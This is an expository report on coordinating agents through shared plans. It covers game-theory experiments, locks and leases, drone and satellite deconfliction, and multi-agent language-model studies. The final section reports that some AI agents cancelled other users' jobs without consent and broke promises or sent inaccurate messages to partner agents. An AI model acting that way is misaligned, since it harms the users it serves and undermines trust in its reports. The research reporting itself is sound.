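Aumann (1990) used these payoffs in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* to argue that talk can fail even when both sides would benefit from an agreement. Neither agent gains by changing its choice alone if both join or if both run small jobs. "I will join" is self-committing, because if B believes it and joins, A gets 9 by joining and 8 otherwise. But it isn't self-signalling, because A also benefits from B joining when A plans to run a small job, getting 8 instead of 7. A would therefore announce "I will join" in either case, so B learns nothing from the announcement.

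B also needs to be very confident that A will join. If B thinks A will join with probability q, joining earns B an average of 9q and a small job earns 8q + 7(1 − q). Joining is better only if q is above 7/8.

Farrell discussed the argument in 1988, before Aumann's chapter appeared, and thought that it depended on the order of events. He found it compelling if A chooses its action before its message. The argument is less clear if A sends the message first, because A may expect B to believe the message, in which case A does best by joining.

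In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested whether it matters if a player writes a message before or after choosing an action. The participants, mostly students, played ten rounds in Barcelona with changing, anonymous partners. Pairs reached the better outcome 19% of the time without messages and 86% of the time when one player wrote a message and then chose an action. When the sender chose the action first, a cooperative message led to the better outcome in only 46% of cases, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages.

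A general habit of honesty doesn't explain this result. In separate sessions, Charness had other participants play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of the choices were defections.

In the version with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, senders who announced cooperation kept their word 79 times out of 89, or 89% of the time. That is just above the 87.5% needed to make believing the message better than playing safe. At the observed rate, a receiver earns 79.9 points on average by believing the message and 78.9 by playing safe.

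Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found a much weaker effect when both players announced their intentions at the same time. In a game with the same structure as Aumann's, announcements raised the share of pairs that reached the better outcome from 5.5% to 18.5%, but mismatches also rose, from 27% to 47%. Even when both players had announced cooperation, they cooperated less than half the time. In a similar game, the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, so a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. Announcements in that game raised the share of pairs that reached the better outcome from 2% to 70%.

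This contrast supports Aumann's explanation, though the second game was also slightly easier, since cooperating required 80% confidence instead of 87.5%. Both these players and those in Barcelona sent their messages before acting, so the order of events can't explain why these players did so much worse. The number of speakers might explain it. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of such experiments, Agranov finds that messages from one player are highly effective in these games when both players stand to gain equally, while results vary more when both players send messages.

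A software agent that queues its action before publishing a plan is like the senders whose messages had little effect. Readers of the plan usually can't tell whether the agent queued the action first.

### When the agents want different things

In the race for compute, each agent did better by requesting 8 units than by requesting 4, whatever the others did. The announcement "I will request 4" fails both tests. The agent wants the others to request 4 regardless of its own plan, and it has no reason to request 4 itself even if they believe the announcement.

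The conflict is milder in the game of Chicken. Suppose two agents want to use a busy network link, and each can yield or press ahead. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one presses ahead, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both press ahead, they get nothing. Each wants the other to yield, so each has a reason to announce that it will press ahead, even if it plans to yield. An agent may also hurry to announce first, to force the other to yield.

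In the battle of the sexes, another standard game, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. An announcement is credible because neither gains by misleading the other, but two conflicting announcements cancel out. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) shows that talk can produce partial coordination in such games, but never complete coordination if the players' preferences conflict even slightly.

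Experiments with people fit this reasoning fairly well. For the joint-job games, the table shows the share of pairs that reached the better outcome. For the other two games, it shows the share that reached either equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice.

| Game | Figures from | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint job, no reason to mislead | Clark and colleagues | 2% | – | 70% |
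| Joint job, some reason to mislead | Clark and colleagues | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Joint job, some reason to mislead | Charness | 19% | 86% | – |
| Battle of the sexes | Agranov | 48% | 95% | 55% |
| Chicken | Agranov | 48% | 53% | – |

### Private advice from a mediator

In Chicken, a mediator can achieve something that announcements can't. If the two agents choose independently, one equilibrium has each pressing ahead with probability 1/3. Yielding and pressing ahead then have the same expected payoff of about 4.67, since (2/3)·6 + (1/3)·2 = (2/3)·7, but both agents press ahead in an average of one round out of nine.

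*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) develops an idea Aumann first published in 1974. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: only A presses ahead, only B does, or both yield. It then privately advises each agent to play its own part in that outcome. If both obey, they never clash, and each earns an average of (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

The advice isn't binding, but each agent does best by obeying if the other does. An agent advised to press ahead knows that the other was advised to yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent advised to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or press ahead, so it gets an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. A scheme is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its advice while the others follow theirs.

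The mediator can raise the average payoff to 5.25 by advising both agents to yield in half of cases and only one, chosen with equal probability, in the other half. It can't raise the average further, because if it advised both to yield more often, an agent told to yield would do better to press ahead.

The scheme works only if the advice stays private. If an agent advised to yield could see that the other had the same advice, it would press ahead and take 7 instead of 6. If all advice were public, the agents would follow it only when it matched an ordinary equilibrium. The best equal result would then be 4.67 again, so publishing every plan in full would remove the gain.

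In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested private advice on people with slightly different payoffs. People typically followed the advice only when it formed a correlated equilibrium and earned them more than the ordinary equilibria. In one version, following the advice would have earned both players more than any fair correlated equilibrium, but a player advised to yield could gain by not yielding. People were less willing to follow that advice.

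People resist some advice partly because they doubt that the other player will follow it. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) found that people resisted some of the advice when they played with other people but followed it when they played against robots that always obeyed. Agents may therefore be easier to coordinate than people if others know that they are obedient.

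### What makes a plan binding

A commitment is a plan that an agent can't drop, or can't drop without a penalty. The penalty can be small. In the joint-job game, an agent that plans to run a small job gets 8 instead of 7 if it falsely announces that it will join. If it would lose a deposit worth more than 1 by breaking its word, lying would leave it worse off, so the announcement becomes informative. In the race for compute, an agent gains about 1.6 units by requesting 8 when the other four each request 4. A fine above that amount would make a promise to request 4 worth keeping, as long as the others keep theirs.

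In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) tested gradual commitment in a minimum-effort game, where the lowest effort in a group limits everyone's payoff. Players who could talk while committing themselves step by step did better than players with various kinds of non-binding talk. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2015), a softer commitment, a voluntary oath to tell the truth, increased coordination among people by nearly 50%. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of an oath would be for a program.

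Software more often uses reservations and locks. A reservation sets aside part of a resource for a future period, and a lock gives one agent sole use until it releases the lock. Both work because the program that controls the resource denies access to all other agents. They restrict those agents more than the holder, which can still leave the resource unused. For example, an assistant can book tables at several restaurants and use only one.

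If the holder of a lock crashes or stalls, the agents waiting for it can't proceed. Some of Cursor's agents caused this problem by failing to release their locks. Waiting agents can't safely take over a lock, because they can't tell a crashed holder from a slow one.

If the lock is a lease, like those in the AWS outage, an agent that crashes while holding it blocks the others only until the lease expires. Shorter leases reduce the wait but require more renewals. If 10,000 agents each renew every 20 seconds, the system has to handle 500 renewals a second. Renewals can also fail together, as they did in the AWS outage.

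A lease can also expire without its holder noticing. An agent that freezes for two minutes while holding a one-minute lease may keep writing to the resource when it resumes, even though another agent now has it. Checking the lease first doesn't help if the agent freezes between the check and the write. AWS's slow Enactor overwrote a newer plan in much the same way.

The resource can prevent this by checking every write itself. Each new lease gets a higher number, and the holder attaches that number to everything it writes. The resource stores the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one.

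Agents that need several locks can also block one another. If A holds file 1 and waits for file 2 while B holds file 2 and waits for file 1, neither can continue, a situation programmers call deadlock. Programmers can prevent deadlock by numbering the files and making every agent take its locks in ascending order. Each agent then waits only for a file with a higher number than any it holds. Agents can't end up waiting for one another in a circle, because the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round.

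### When everyone revises at once

Agents can also keep changing their plans in response to each other before anyone acts. Suppose two agents both plan to use server 1. Each reads the other's plan and switches to server 2, then reads the new plan and switches back. Farrell and Rabin call this a "sidewalk shuffle", after pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other.

The five agents that share a capacity of three can do the same, making planned demand alternate between 5 and 0. This does no harm while only plans change, but if the deadline falls when planned demand is 5, all five will ask.

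When agents' interests coincide, they can coordinate by talking for long enough. If two agents announce a server at random in each round and stop once their announcements differ, they have less than a 0.1% chance of still clashing after ten rounds. But this works only if the agents choose independently, and copies of one model may keep announcing the same server as each other.

A more reliable remedy is to let agents revise one at a time. When all five plan to ask, the first sees a planned demand of 5 and withdraws, and the second sees 4 and also withdraws. The other three see that planned demand now matches the capacity of 3 and keep their plans, so the plans stop changing after one pass.

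Taking turns isn't enough to reach a stable arrangement if the agents want incompatible things. Suppose A wants to share a server with B to use B's stored data, while B wants a server to itself. B moves away, A follows, and this can repeat for as long as they are allowed to revise their plans.

A deadline stops agents from endlessly revising their plans in response to one another, but it also affects what each agent gets. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) analyse games in which players can revise their plans at random moments until a deadline. In a two-player game, if one outcome is best for both players, it is the only equilibrium outcome. If each player prefers a different equilibrium, the result depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets a chance to revise.

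A simpler method is priority, in which the operator ranks the agents and each plans around the final plans of those above it. The agents then know who decides, which is also why announcements by one player were so effective in the battle of the sexes.

But a ranking can fail to produce a plan that suits everyone, even when one exists. Suppose A can use either server and B can use only server 1. If A ranks higher and picks server 1, B gets nothing, although A could have used server 2. The operator can avoid this by letting the agent with fewer options choose first. If the agents belong to rivals, the ranking may also need to rotate, so that the same owner doesn't lose every time.

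### Five conditions for a useful plan

Other agents can rely on a published plan only if it is credible, specific, timely, stable and monitored. A plan is credible if the agent publishing it would gain nothing by misleading the others, or would lose more than it gained.

A specific plan names the resource, the amount and the time. If four of the agents in the race for compute each plan to request 4 units and the fifth announces only that it will need "some", total demand could be anywhere from 18 to 24 units, so the others can't tell whether it will exceed the capacity of 20.

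To be timely, a plan has to appear early enough for other agents to change theirs. If moving a job takes ten minutes, five minutes' notice is too short. But the earlier an agent publishes its plan, the less stable the plan is likely to be, because there is more time for something to force a change.

Small failures of stability add up when many agents depend on one another. If 14 agents each keep to their plans 95% of the time, independently of one another, all 14 do so less than half the time. If the large job in the joint-job game needs three partners who are each 95% reliable, all three turn up 86% of the time, which is below the 7/8 (87.5%) needed to make joining worthwhile. Spare capacity on a server can keep one broken plan from ruining the others, but it doesn't help with a job that needs every agent.

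Monitoring means checking what agents do against what they announced. Fines and deposits depend on it, because someone has to notice a breach before anyone can punish it. An agent's record may also be a better guide than its announcements when it has a reason to mislead. Duffy and Feltovich's *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* found that when talk shouldn't be credible, seeing what a player did in the previous round works better than hearing what the player intends.

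Partial monitoring may achieve very little. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) let players watch one another's choices as they made them. Almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when everyone could see everyone else. When players were arranged in a ring and could see only their immediate neighbours, groups did no better than those whose players could not see any of the others' choices.

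## Shared plans in airspace and orbit

Operators of delivery drones, satellites and airliners already exchange plans automatically. Their plans are usually credible, because nobody gains from a collision and others can check the plans by tracking the vehicles. If sharing plans failed even under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect it to work well on a server or in a market.

### How drones reserve airspace

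When a delivery drone flies out of its pilot's sight, the pilot can't watch for other drones. Operators in the United States can instead separate their flights before take-off, a procedure known as strategic deconfliction. Under the ASTM F3548-21 standard, it works roughly like this:

1. The operator's software describes the flight as a series of volumes, each a block of airspace with a start and end time.
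2. It asks a discovery service who has filed plans nearby, then gets the details directly from those operators' software.
3. If any volumes overlap in both space and time, it changes the route or the departure time.
4. It files the plan, along with the current version number of every nearby plan. If a number is missing or out of date, the discovery service rejects the filing and the software has to check again.
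5. During the flight, it compares the drone's position with the plan and alerts nearby operators if the drone leaves its volumes.

The fourth step stops an operator from filing on the strength of old information, which was the slow Enactor's mistake in the AWS outage.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) first authorised two companies, Zipline and Wing, to fly commercial drones in the same airspace near Dallas in July 2024. According to DroneLife (2026), Wing and another company, Flytrex, flew about 8,000 operations in overlapping airspace over two towns in January and February 2026. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of the 31 active days, and the system kept every flight clear of the others.

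These are the companies' own figures, and the traffic was light. Spread over ten hours a day, 8,000 operations come to about 13 an hour at each site, so few drones would have come close to each other even without a plan. It would help to know how many plans the software had to change and how often drones come close in similar traffic without coordination. These results also cover only two companies, and the system is meant for many. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA's evaluation included 17 service providers and operators as of January 2026.

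The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on an earlier field test, says that sharing plans made operators more aware of surrounding traffic and better able to replan. It also lists two gaps in putting the standard into practice. One is deciding when a provider's system counts as out of service, which affects how others should treat the plans it holds. The other is checking whether an operator's flights, taken together, keep to their plans often enough.

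In Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, the company and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory simulated drones that kept to their plans at the standard's rate of 95%. Deconfliction made the simulated flights safer, both in simple traffic and in a more varied mix of deliveries and inspections. Unlike the Texas flights, a simulation can compare the same traffic with and without shared plans, but its results depend on how well it models the drones' errors.

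### Who gives way when the first to file wins

The standard lets high-priority flights, such as emergency missions, override others. Between flights of equal priority, the first plan filed usually stands and later ones must fit around it. This settles each conflict at once, so operators don't keep revising their plans in response to one another. But it favours operators that know their schedules early.

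Suppose an inspection company reserves a long corridor above a railway for 9 a.m. to noon the next day. At 10:55 that morning, a delivery company gets an order and wants to cross the corridor at 11:00. Its drone has to wait or go around, even if the inspection drone is several miles away. The inspection company has no reason to reserve less, much like the assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town.

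If the company instead filed 18 short sections, each for ten minutes, it would block any one point for ten minutes instead of three hours. A gust or a late start could then more easily put the drone outside its volume. The operator takes on that risk, while others get most of the benefit. A regulator could limit the size of volumes or charge for them. In NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*, operators can also sometimes negotiate to share overlapping volumes without replanning, though an operator that filed first has little reason to agree.

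### How Starlink satellites avoid collisions

SpaceX's Starlink network has more than 11,000 satellites, about two thirds of all active spacecraft in low Earth orbit. SpaceX publishes an ephemeris for each satellite, a table of predicted positions that includes planned manoeuvres, and updates it hourly. The files cover the next 72 hours and include the uncertainty of each prediction, according to Starlink's page for satellite operators. The US Space Force and SpaceX's own platform compare these paths with those of other objects and send warnings. If the risk of a collision is too high, the satellite plans and makes an avoidance manoeuvre without waiting for a person.

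In a July filing with the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day. The count for the previous six months was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

Most of these manoeuvres avoided collisions that were unlikely to happen. Starlink satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas SpaceX puts the industry standard at 1 in 10,000. If the risk had been exactly 3 in 10 million each time, skipping every manoeuvre would have caused an average of 0.06 collisions. Some risks were much higher, so the true figure is larger, but it can't be calculated from the number of manoeuvres alone. The trend is also hard to interpret because, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers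 between December and May*, the fleet is growing and SpaceX has lowered its threshold.

Automatic avoidance manoeuvres could in principle make further manoeuvres necessary. Mediasat's *Супутники Starlink за пів року здійснили понад 207 тис. маневрів ухилення* (2026) relays a warning from the magazine *The Space Review* that one satellite's manoeuvre can change the forecasts for others and set off a cascade of new close approaches. The filing shows no obvious sign of this. Each Starlink satellite averaged three to four manoeuvres a month, about the same as in early 2025. This average is a crude test because it would miss a cascade confined to one crowded orbit.

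The calm is probably because usually only one side moves. If two satellites on a collision course both climbed by the same amount, they would still be on a collision course. SpaceX normally takes responsibility for moving. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two operators may agree that the visiting satellite moves well in advance and the Starlink satellite moves near the closest approach if any risk remains. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

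Starlink's record is therefore mostly evidence that one large operator can avoid other operators' satellites when it knows where they are going. Two fleets of that size might not agree as easily on which one should use fuel to move out of the way.

### When satellites don't share their orbits

SpaceX reported that in 22 cases during the same six months, a satellite could not reduce the risk as intended, about one case for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

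| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of drifting or unidentified objects | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate orbit data | 5 |
| Outage of the service that delivers warnings | 3 |
| Manoeuvring satellite with an inaccurate published orbit | 1 |
| Manoeuvring satellite with no published orbit | 1 |

Better sharing by operators might have prevented seven of these. It would probably have done little about the twelve in the first row, because dead satellites and debris have no operator predicting their paths. Sharing also creates dependence, since the outages left Starlink satellites without warnings in time to act.

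In October 2026 SpaceX published figures that make secrecy look like a much bigger problem. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), the company counted about 164,000 close approaches over six months that occurred within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink satellites had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites during 2026, and only about half of these belonged to operators that shared orbit data. Not all the approaches were dangerous, so the 164,000 figure measures how often an unannounced manoeuvre could have caught Starlink unprepared.

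Clubic's *Starlink frôle la collision* (2026) describes two close passes involving Starlink satellites. On 1 October 2025, another satellite was due to pass 9 kilometres from a Starlink satellite, but about four and a half hours beforehand the other satellite manoeuvred and cut the expected distance to 57 metres. SpaceX's cameras detected the change, and the Starlink satellite moved to widen the gap to a kilometre. In August 2026, the warning of a close pass came only 30 minutes ahead, too late for the Starlink satellite to fire its engines. It turned its solar panels edge-on to present a smaller target, and the two objects passed 134 metres apart.

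According to SpaceX, some operators keep their manoeuvres private to protect commercial information, and others can't get their government's permission to share them (Tesla Mag, *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, 2026). *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches* (UA.News) reports that no global treaty or standard requires them to share. The operators that don't share are mostly Chinese and Russian, but some are American, European or Japanese. SpaceX is campaigning for disclosure and gains more from it than anyone else, so independent checks of its figures would be useful.

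### The close approach of December 2025

Responsibility for a plan can easily end up with no organisation, as the best-known dispute shows. On 10 December 2025 a Kinetica 1 rocket from the Chinese company CAS Space put nine satellites into orbit. Two days later one of them passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering, said that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of existing satellites.

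*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (Wall, 2025) quotes two replies from CAS Space. The company said it chooses every launch window to avoid known satellites and debris, as the rules require. It added that the close approach, if confirmed, came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had separated from the rocket, long after its launch mission had ended. It also offered to help and called for renewed cooperation between the two countries' space industries.

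In Jonathan's Space Report (2026), the astronomer Jonathan McDowell accepted CAS Space's point that launch checks usually cover less than two days. US tracking data came too late for SpaceX to move its satellite, though the Space Force catalogued this launch faster than similar recent ones. McDowell still urged operators, including Chinese ones, to publish their orbits.

Both companies' statements can therefore be true. The launch company had done its check, but the satellites' owners had not provided predictions that SpaceX could use, and the public catalogue was not yet up to date. In its July filing, SpaceX attributes three of the 22 cases to this launch and blames a "launch screening gap", which can last from a day to several weeks. Two more cases followed launches of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, so the gap isn't unique to Chinese launches. SpaceX deals with it by releasing its own satellites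 into low, sparsely used orbits and publishing their paths within hours.

### How two aircraft agree to move in opposite directions

SpaceX's *Stargaze* compares satellites with airliners, which it says avoid collisions because they broadcast their positions and flight plans. But airliners also have controllers with the authority to direct them, and onboard collision-avoidance systems as a last resort.

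That last defence is TCAS II, a collision-avoidance unit that most airliners carry. It repeatedly queries nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time until a possible collision. If that time falls to roughly 15 to 35 seconds, the unit selects a climb or a descent for its own aircraft. It then sends the other aircraft's unit a message that rules out the same choice, so if one aircraft is to climb, the other may only descend. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

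The units need only one compatible pair of directions, and the fixed tie-break prevents them from switching back and forth. They don't need information about where either aircraft is going or why. The units only advise, so the pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the jets' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

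The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and they kept descending when the controller, who didn't know what the TCAS units had advised, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, and all 71 people on board died.

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated, and if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, they would probably have separated too. The danger arose because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. In their 2004 report, the German investigators found that the rules on which one crews should follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a similar conflict between instructions.

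International rules now clearly require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller says otherwise. A later version of the software is also better at detecting when an aircraft is not following its advisory, so it can reverse the advisories to both aircraft. An operator that adds an arbiter to agents that already coordinate among themselves would likewise need to decide which source the agents must follow and what happens when one of them doesn't.

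### Why other shared resources are harder

Aircraft and satellites follow well-understood physics, so one format can describe any operator's plan, and outsiders can check it. Nicolls estimates that SpaceX's cameras track about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits. Plans to rewrite part of a codebase have no such standard format, and nobody can extrapolate an AI agent's next edit from its last one.

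There is also usually room for both vehicles. A satellite uses some fuel to move aside, and a drone loses a few minutes. In the race for compute, by contrast, total demand exceeded capacity, so an agent that yielded got no compute. Sharing plans can reveal such a shortage in advance but can't remove it.

The benefit of sharing plans is hard to measure, even in orbit, because no one has randomly assigned some operators to publish their plans and others to keep them private. SpaceX could offer a partial comparison by reporting late warnings separately for the half of its neighbours that share data and the half that don't. But operators that share may also have better engines and more careful staff, so sharing might not fully explain a lower rate of late warnings among them.

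## What language-model agents do when they can talk

Drone and satellite operators exchange plans in formats that engineers agreed on in advance. Language-model agents can describe a plan in ordinary words, so they could share plans for a codebase, a calendar or a budget without waiting for a standard. Researchers have tested this in several settings since 2024. The agents usually send many messages, but a group still tends to do worse than one agent doing all the work.

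### Five agents and a lake

In the simulation GovSim, five copies of a language model harvest a shared stock that regrows, such as the fish in a lake. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used it in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether the models could avoid destroying the stock. *Theory of Scene* (2026) restates the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit of 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

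If the five agents take 10 units each, the remaining 50 double back to 100, and they can repeat this until the game ends. If one of them takes 12 every round and the others keep taking 10, the next four rounds start with 96, 88, 72 and 40 units, and in the fifth round there isn't enough for everyone. The group ends up with 248 units instead of at least 600.

In GovSim, most models failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Piatti and colleagues found that communication was key to success. But during the discussion period agents also learn how much each of them has just taken, so they can check on one another as well as make promises.

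According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures came from the agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of each catch. GovSim has an optional hint, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that tells agents the most each can catch without shrinking the stock if everyone catches that amount, so they don't have to work it out themselves.

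Better reasoning seems to solve only part of the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends the fishing game by letting the agents govern themselves. They can fine those who take too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five agents. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat, and so did starting with a reserve.

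In SanctSim, a related game from 2025, players can pay to punish those who contribute too little to a common fund. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that models built for reasoning avoided paying to punish others and contributed less, which left everyone worse off. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. As in the race for compute, an agent that understands the problem may still do better by taking more.

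### Two agents writing code together

Conflicting interests matter less when two agents work on the same software. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Both agents started from the same code, but each had to add a different feature and saw only the description of its own. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew the features could coexist. However, the reference solutions written separately for each feature clashed in 77% of tasks.

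Each agent worked on its own virtual machine and could message the other at any time. Messages appeared in the recipient's prompt at its next step. At the end, the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they had one agent build both features.

| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
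| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 6% | 5% |

Pairs succeeded 41–61% less often than single agents, excluding the last model, which could hardly do the tasks. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, agents exchanged 10 to 30 messages per task and used 15–20% of their tokens on them. The messages reduced merge conflicts, in which two sets of changes can't be combined automatically, but didn't raise the success rate.

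An example from Khatua and colleagues suggests why. Two agents are changing the function that saves an image. One says which call it will add, and the other says which block it will edit and concludes that they won't conflict. Later the first agent realises that its feature works only if the function doesn't return early. By then the second agent has finished. They had agreed on where to edit, but whether the features worked together depended on what the code did.

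Khatua and colleagues trace the failures to three problems. Many messages were vague, inaccurate or too late to affect a decision, and agents sometimes left direct questions unanswered. Agents also broke explicit promises or ignored the point where they had agreed to join their code. They often misjudged what the other agent was doing, and overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly. Each agent worked on a separate machine, so it couldn't check what the other said about its own code. In a few runs, the agents successfully divided roles or parts of the code, or negotiated a solution.

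### From two agents to eighty

At Cursor, the file lock that kept twenty agents waiting was also fragile. An agent could crash while holding the lock, try to acquire it again while already holding it, or change the shared file without it. Lin's team replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it, much as the drone service rejects a plan based on old version numbers.

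Lin describes the new system as simpler and more robust. But the agents became risk-averse, making small, safe changes while none of them took on the hard problems. Rejecting outdated writes protects a file but doesn't assign the difficult work, so the team next added planner agents to do that. An "integrator" agent, meant to check quality and resolve conflicts, caused more bottlenecks than it removed, because the worker agents could already resolve conflicts themselves.

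Anthropic compared several generations of its models on a similar problem. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the project only when someone merges them.

Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of code in an agent's files that other agents wrote. This measure gives more weight to files in which the agent wrote more of the code. An agent scores zero if it works only on files that no other agent works on.

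| Models | Pull requests | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few merged, many abandoned after conflicts | Agents changed the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most merged | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Relatively high sharing |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this waste, largely because their agents hardly worked together. Keeping to separate files is sensible when the parts are independent, but in a game, where one part often needs changes in another, it can leave the parts badly matched.

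Every group's game was too fast for people to play, had an incomprehensible interface and was very hard to learn. Sonnet 5's result is therefore evidence of better cooperation on files, but it doesn't show that the cooperation improved the game.

Groups did better when one agent's mistake couldn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266. Separate agents, each assigned a piece of code, found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. Roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories that the separate agents searched. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient if those flaws are excluded. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than either alone.

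### One agent for each user

In each of these coding experiments, all the agents worked for one owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single coordinator agent that served every user. Only some of the teams could talk. The study came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and tested Anthropic's models alongside some from OpenAI and Alibaba.

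The four settings were an overnight computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and a shared order or booking. The researchers plan to publish all but the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table shows how close two Anthropic models came to the best possible result in the first three settings. The clinic figure is the share of urgent patients who were booked in time and whose displaced patient was also rebooked.

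| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, talking team | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts given in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the budget setting, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a list of jobs, and the jobs together needed more tokens than the budget allowed. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens against a budget of 100 million. Talking helped considerably, since silent teams scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But as teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

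Agents could cancel or shrink each other's jobs. The OpenAI and Alibaba models did this without consent about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it in the same scenario, so the total score can improve while a user loses work without being asked. A Claude model judged whether agents had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

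In the merge queue, four users each wanted a bug fix released before a deadline, and the testing machines didn't have time for all four. The coordinator almost always merged the most valuable fixes first. The teams merged the more valuable fix first in only 19–49% of pairs, so less important fixes often took the testing time that more important ones needed.

### When a leader helps

Paliskara and colleagues gave the budget teams an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and led the other agents. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams with 4 or 8 users beat even the coordinator.

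In Anthropic's swarms, by contrast, neither appointing one agent as chief executive nor assigning roles such as programmer or play tester made much difference. Anthropic doesn't explain why.

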